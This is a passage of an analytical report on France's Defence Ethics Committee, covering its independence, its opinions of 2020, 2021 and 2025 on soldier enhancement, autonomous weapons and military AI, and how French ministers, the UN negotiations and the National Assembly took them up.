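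The need for security clearance is a weaker argument for relying on insiders, because if the ministry can clear a banker and a neurologist, it can also clear a human rights lawyer or a university philosopher. The committee does need members with military experience for their operational knowledge, but it does not need 13 of them.

One argument against the committee's independence is that the minister chooses every member and decides who gets a second term, which gives first-term members a reason not to cause trouble. Serving officers and officials also depend on the ministry for their careers, and few people find it easy to criticise an employer that is considering them for promotion. Gostiaux, Lecam and Rouanet de Berchoux all moved up in rank or post while on the committee, though these were ordinary career steps and there is no sign that any was a reward.

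This dependence matters more because the 13 members with a ministry or military background could meet the quorum of 12 without any of the other five. Without published dissents, readers might not learn that those five had disagreed. But the 13 are not a bloc, since a retired general has little to fear from a minister, and a military doctor may see an implant very differently from an engineer who buys equipment.

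The HCECM, also a military advisory body, has a firmer legal basis than the ethics committee. Parliament created it by law in 2005, and it reports to the president and Parliament. Its ten members are independent and unpaid, according to the HCECM's *Perspectives 2035 de la condition militaire* (2025). The ethics committee is based on a ministerial order, which a minister can amend or repeal without asking Parliament.

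On 10 November 2026 the Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH), France's national human rights institution, called on the government to press for a binding international protocol on autonomous weapons. The CNCDH is an outside body with a status similar to that of an independent administrative authority. The ethics committee's members could make the same recommendation, but to the minister who appoints them.

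The minister could meet much of the objection by reserving the six "qualified" seats for people who have never worked for the ministry, and letting an outside institution such as the Council of State choose some of them. This modest change would keep the committee's officers and engineers and add members independent of the minister.

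## How ministers and Parliament have used the committee's advice

The founding order allows the minister to ignore an opinion, and the ministry does not appear to publish any regular account of which recommendations it has followed. It is also hard to tell whether the committee influenced the minister or simply agreed, because it has often endorsed what the minister already thought. The best evidence of influence is an official text that uses wording from an opinion, or an official's acknowledgement that the wording came from one. By that measure, the 2021 opinion on autonomous weapons has had the most effect. It changed how France describes these weapons and proposes to regulate them more than it changed which ones France rejects.

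### The enhanced soldier

In its opinion of 18 September 2020, the committee wanted research on soldier enhancement to continue and was ready to allow some implants and drugs if their benefits outweighed their risks. It ruled out genetic modification, as well as changes that would weaken a soldier's free will or control over the use of force, or make it hard to return to civilian life.

Jeangène Vilmer, a member at the time, gave a starker summary, in which the committee accepted measures that do not enter the body and ruled out others, such as genetic engineering. He left out the invasive but permissible measures that most of the opinion is about.

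When Parly presented the opinion in December 2020, she was stricter than the committee about what the French forces should do now. She said that invasive enhancement was not on their agenda and that they would look for alternatives, such as putting a chip in a uniform instead of under the skin. She said France would say yes to Iron Man's armour but no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation. But she also warned that other countries did not share France's scruples and that France had to prepare for that future. She therefore kept open the option of research, as the committee had advised.

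There is some evidence that the committee's 2020 advice lasted. The *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, the ministry's English version of the committee's 2025 opinion, refers to the ministry's "doctrine in this area". The committee says this doctrine requires respect for human dignity, harmless interventions and protection of soldiers' physical and mental health. The only source it cites for the doctrine is its own 2020 opinion.

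If they are right, their advice became ministry policy in a little over four years. They are not neutral, but Parly had asked them open questions in January 2020 and had no declared policy for them to endorse. Their advice is therefore more likely to have had real influence here than on fully autonomous weapons, which France had already rejected.

### Two categories of autonomous weapon

The most influential part of the Defence Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion is a pair of definitions that distinguish lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, in French SALA) from partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS, in French SALIA).

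The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that people have programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, which makes it likely to go beyond the limits that command first set. Its software may also decide on actions without command assessing the situation, which means a commander weighing all the relevant factors and choosing how to carry out the mission.

A partially autonomous weapon must meet two tests. First, commanders assess the situation and then take responsibility for assigning the weapon tasks, such as identifying, classifying, intercepting or engaging targets, within limits of time and space and under set conditions. Second, the weapon has safeguards or built-in features that prevent failures and misuse, and that stop commanders from giving up their duty to assess and report on the situation. It cannot take a lethal initiative that would extend what it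 is allowed to do.

Weapons that are merely automated fall below both categories. Jeangène Vilmer explained that an automated weapon such as a mine always reacts the same way to the same trigger, while an autonomous weapon can adjust to a changing environment. He thought several existing weapons could count as partially autonomous, including the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, "loitering munitions" that circle over an area before striking.

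The committee gave four reasons for rejecting fully autonomous weapons:

- They would break the chain of command.
- They would conflict with the constitutional principle of free disposal of the armed forces.
- They would give no assurance of compliance with international humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects civilians and limits how wars are fought.
- They would contradict French military ethics and soldiers' commitments to honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force.

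The first two reasons concern the state's control over its own forces, so they should persuade a general with no interest in the wider ethical debate. The committee wanted France to refuse to use, manufacture or export such weapons, but to keep researching how to defend against them.

For partially autonomous weapons, the committee set five conditions, which it called the "5 Cs". *Command* requires an unbroken chain of responsibility and control. *Risk control* requires testing, validation and systematic feedback from use. *Compliance* requires legal checks throughout the weapon's life. *Competence* covers soldiers' training and the awareness of those in authority. *Confidence* requires qualifying the critical automated functions, keeping control over hardware and software, and formally recording who is responsible for what.

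Some of the 25 guidelines under these broad headings are specific enough to rule out a design. For every mission, command must define the target, the limits of space and time, and the rules of engagement, and the weapon must never be able to depart from them without the chain of command's involvement. Only the chain of command may change targets during a mission. One weapon may not give another a mission outside the original limits without prior approval.

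The committee was less firm about weapons that keep learning during a mission, asking only that someone clearly specify the conditions. This is a weak point in the guidelines, because learning is one of the most likely ways for a weapon's behaviour to come to differ from what its commander expected.

### From the opinion to the United Nations

France's rejection of fully autonomous weapons did not come from the committee's advice. Jeangène Vilmer dates it to 2013, years before the members began work. The committee itself described the decision as the government's and called it "unquestionably sound". Parly again said no to "killer robots" in May 2021, days after the committee's opinion came out, but she was repeating her January 2020 speech almost word for word.

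In its first response, reported by ActuIA, the ministry described fully autonomous weapons in terms very close to the committee's definition, as weapons able to change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework originally set. It condemned any wish to develop, use or export them but put off taking a view on partially autonomous weapons.

On 27 September 2021, five months after the opinion, France submitted a working paper, *Possible consensus recommendations*, to the UN group of governmental experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The clearest acknowledgement of the committee's influence is in the paper's final paragraph, where France wrote that its guidance rested on its earlier working papers and built on the recommendations of "its independent Defence Ethics Committee". The opinion and the working paper have a good deal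 in common, as the table shows.

| Point | Committee, April 2021 | France at the UN, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapon | Can change its rules of operation and act without command's assessment | Can act without any human supervision or link to command, by setting its own objectives or changing its programme or mission without human approval |
| What to refuse | Use, manufacture and export | Development, acquisition and use |
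| Partially autonomous weapon | Command assigns it critical tasks after assessing the situation | The same, in nearly identical words |
| Purpose of safeguards | To prevent failures, misuse and the surrender of human prerogatives | The same, with "diversion" added |
| Rules for partially autonomous weapons | The "5 Cs" and detailed guidelines for France | National measures on legal review, risk, training, responsibility and human control |

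The wording in the third and fourth rows is so similar that one was very likely borrowed from the other. France also used the committee's distinction between the two categories in the negotiations, proposing that states commit to renouncing fully autonomous weapons and regulate the others nationally.

France also wanted humans always to define and approve the rules of use and engagement, a principle Parly had set out at Saclay before the committee existed. The proposed commitment does not mention exports, which the committee had rejected and the ministry had condemned in its first response. France may have judged that an export ban would be harder for other states to accept.

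In July 2026 the Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich told colleagues that the government had based its killer-robot doctrine on the committee's 2021 opinion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026). That is a fair account of the doctrine's categories and safeguards, but it gives the opinion too much credit for the refusal of such weapons.

### The dispute over a narrow definition

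If the distinction limits "fully autonomous" to weapons that rewrite their own rules, France has rejected only weapons that no army wants, since a weapon that ignores its orders is useless to its owner. The weapons that armies do want fall into the other category and look more acceptable by comparison.

Jeangène Vilmer raised this objection himself in June 2021 and called it a legitimate concern. He replied that the members had not intended to legitimise any category of weapon. Engineers add autonomy by degrees, but people had been treating it as something a weapon either has or lacks. Naming the middle category moved the discussion to the weapons that matter, whose legitimacy would depend on meeting the committee's criteria. He also conceded that the idea was not new, because the United States had distinguished autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in 2012.

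He is right that a debate confined to imaginary weapons would be of little use, and the guidelines do limit partially autonomous ones. But he answers an objection about effects by describing the members' intentions. In the UN paper five months later, France proposed an international commitment on weapons nobody had and left those already in use to each state's own policies. The committee's guidelines could still restrain French forces, but a state with looser standards could sign up to the French proposal and change very little.

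Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, presented the two categories as the French approach, citing the committee, but called the criterion too formal and open to circumvention. He argued that a threshold gives states a reason to build weapons just below it that they can quickly switch to greater autonomy in wartime. He cautiously compared this to countries that stay just short of a nuclear weapon.

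The committee had partly anticipated the problem. One of its six principles is that the distinction must rest on technical and organisational safeguards as well as proper human use. This helps, but other states have no obvious way to check software safeguards, which are also easier to remove than hardware ones.

Pribetich's report accompanied a draft resolution that he and other Socialists had tabled in May 2026. The resolution called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and a common European position. The Assembly's European affairs committee examined it on 17 June and, at Pribetich's request, added a reference to the ethics committee. It also accepted an amendment by Constance Le Grip, from Macron's party, defining partially autonomous weapons so that the proposed ban would not be read as covering them.

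Pribetich supported her amendment, but his example of a partially autonomous weapon showed how hard the category is to define. He cited a remotely guided missile, though France's 2021 paper excludes remotely operated systems from the discussion.

Le Grip also proposed replacing "effective" human control with "appropriate" human control, a change that might follow from the committee's approach, but the deputies rejected her amendment. She thought "effective" implied direct and continuous intervention throughout a mission. Pribetich objected that control is effective only if a person understands the system well enough, can spot its errors, has the time and means to intervene, and has the power to change or stop what it does.

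His test is stricter than the committee's. The committee asks for emergency deactivation only "if necessary" and lets commanders assign an engagement in advance. His test could therefore rule out some weapons that the committee would allow, such as a munition that loses contact with its operator before it strikes.

### Adjustable automation in the 2025 opinion

The committee's third major opinion on new technology, which covers the armed forces' use of AI, caused the most open disagreement. The members finished it in January 2025, and it came out in February, around the time of the international AI summit in Paris. It contains nine principles and 12 recommendations. The members describe its subject as much wider than autonomous weapons.

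In the disputed passage, the sixth recommendation, the committee reasons that the acceptable level of automation depends on the circumstances. It therefore recommends that AI, where appropriate, "enable the level of automation of certain functions to be adjusted" according to the judgement of command and its delegates. The French original has equivalent wording.

The members thought a purely human response might be too slow in high-intensity combat, or against enemy automated systems or attacks by many weapons at once. They also wanted decision aids robust enough to suggest reliable "reflex" solutions to a commander too overloaded to think clearly. Relying on these suggestions is risky because such a commander is also the least able to notice a bad one.

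The Defence Ethics Committee also sets limits in the opinion, insisting that people must still decide whether to accept or refuse a risk, that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, and that human responsibility is "an inalienable principle". Commanders must be free to decide against the system's advice, and the members consider doubts about its results legitimate.

The committee does not explain which functions commanders may automate further, so a reader cannot tell whether "certain functions" includes the decision to fire. Its list of possible military uses includes "targeting support, or even targeting" and "combat decision support, or even combat decision-making".

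The members also relaxed an earlier rule, or at least restated it more loosely. In 2021 they wanted the chain of command to explicitly approve any new limits for a partially autonomous weapon, even in an emergency. In 2025 they wanted humans to take decisions at the appropriate level and report them to a higher authority, which an officer can do after carrying out the decision.

### The amendment of July 2026

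On 15 July 2026 the resolution reached the Assembly's foreign affairs committee. Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° AE1*, proposed adding the 2025 opinion to the list of texts cited at the start of the resolution. Aurélien Saintoul and his co-signatories belong to La France insoumise, a left-wing opposition party. In their explanatory note, they criticise the opinion as harmless in appearance but ambiguous, and say that it seems to compromise France's refusal of total autonomy. They credit Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs a centre on the geopolitics of technology at the French think tank Ifri, with observing that the position had shifted.

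The deputies' criticism is only partly accurate. They put two phrases in quotation marks that are not in the opinion, one about "flexibility" in automating systems and one about modulating automation "according to circumstances". Their note also gives the document a different title and dates it to 12 February 2025, so they may have worked from a summary published that day. The two phrases leave out the restriction to "certain functions" and the role of command, which makes the recommendation sound more permissive than it is.

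According to the Assemblée nationale record, Saintoul said in the debate that the committee's first position had excluded greater autonomy and that its second had introduced a distinction between autonomy and automation. But the 2021 opinion had allowed partial autonomy and already contained that distinction.

The deputies were right, however, that the 2025 opinion does not expressly repeat the refusal of fully autonomous weapons. The members may have thought this unnecessary, since they presented the opinion as a sequel to the earlier one. Under the 2021 definition, a weapon whose automation a commander turns up or down is still only partially autonomous, because it does not change its own rules. The charge of ambiguity is therefore fair, but the opinion does not reverse the earlier position. The recommendation is also for much the same feature that worried Pribetich in June, the ability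 of a weapon to move quickly to a higher degree of autonomy when a war requires it.

Saintoul and colleagues also claimed that the committee does not officially speak for the government but prepares its opinions in concert with it. They gave no evidence of this coordination. The minister requested this opinion, and the members heard military witnesses and visited military units, but this does not show that officials helped write it. The suspicion is understandable because most members have ties to the ministry. In 2021, when the committee's support was useful abroad, France had called the committee independent.

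Pribetich supported the amendment for nearly the opposite reason. He told his colleagues that the 2025 opinion continued the 2021 one, and that its recommendations aimed to bring AI into military systems without compromising human responsibility and control. His description is closer to Pêcheur's December 2025 account of the committee's job, which combined military superiority with the forces' values. The deputies adopted the amendment, which mentions the opinion without commenting on it. The accusation of ambiguity appears only in the explanatory note, which is not part of the resolution.

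Another deputy, the Green Jean-Louis Roumégas, raised the same problem without blaming the committee. He said that French doctrine was not clear enough about weapons whose automation would vary with circumstances, and asked that researchers, members of Parliament and non-governmental organisations have a larger part in writing it. The committee's opinions have given the government a vocabulary, but they have not yet settled how much freedom a commander may give a weapon in an emergency.

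### The resolution and the call for a treaty

The foreign affairs committee approved the amended resolution with no votes against. The resolution would then either go to the full Assembly for debate or, if nobody requested a debate within 15 days of publication, become final automatically. There appears to be no public record of which happened. In either case, it would not bind the government. Pribetich described it as an indication to the executive, which conducts the negotiations.

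Deputies had timed the resolution for November 2026, when the states party to the convention were due to hold a review conference and decide whether to renew the expert group's mandate. On 10 November that year, the CNCDH called for a binding protocol. The ethics committee did not call for a treaty in any of its 2021 principles or guidelines, though in one of them it recommended that France make its position explicit internationally.

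The CNCDH gave its advice from outside the ministry, but its influence will be no easier to measure. According to Pribetich, France had already supported the idea of a binding instrument, so signing one would not show that the government had followed the commission's advice.
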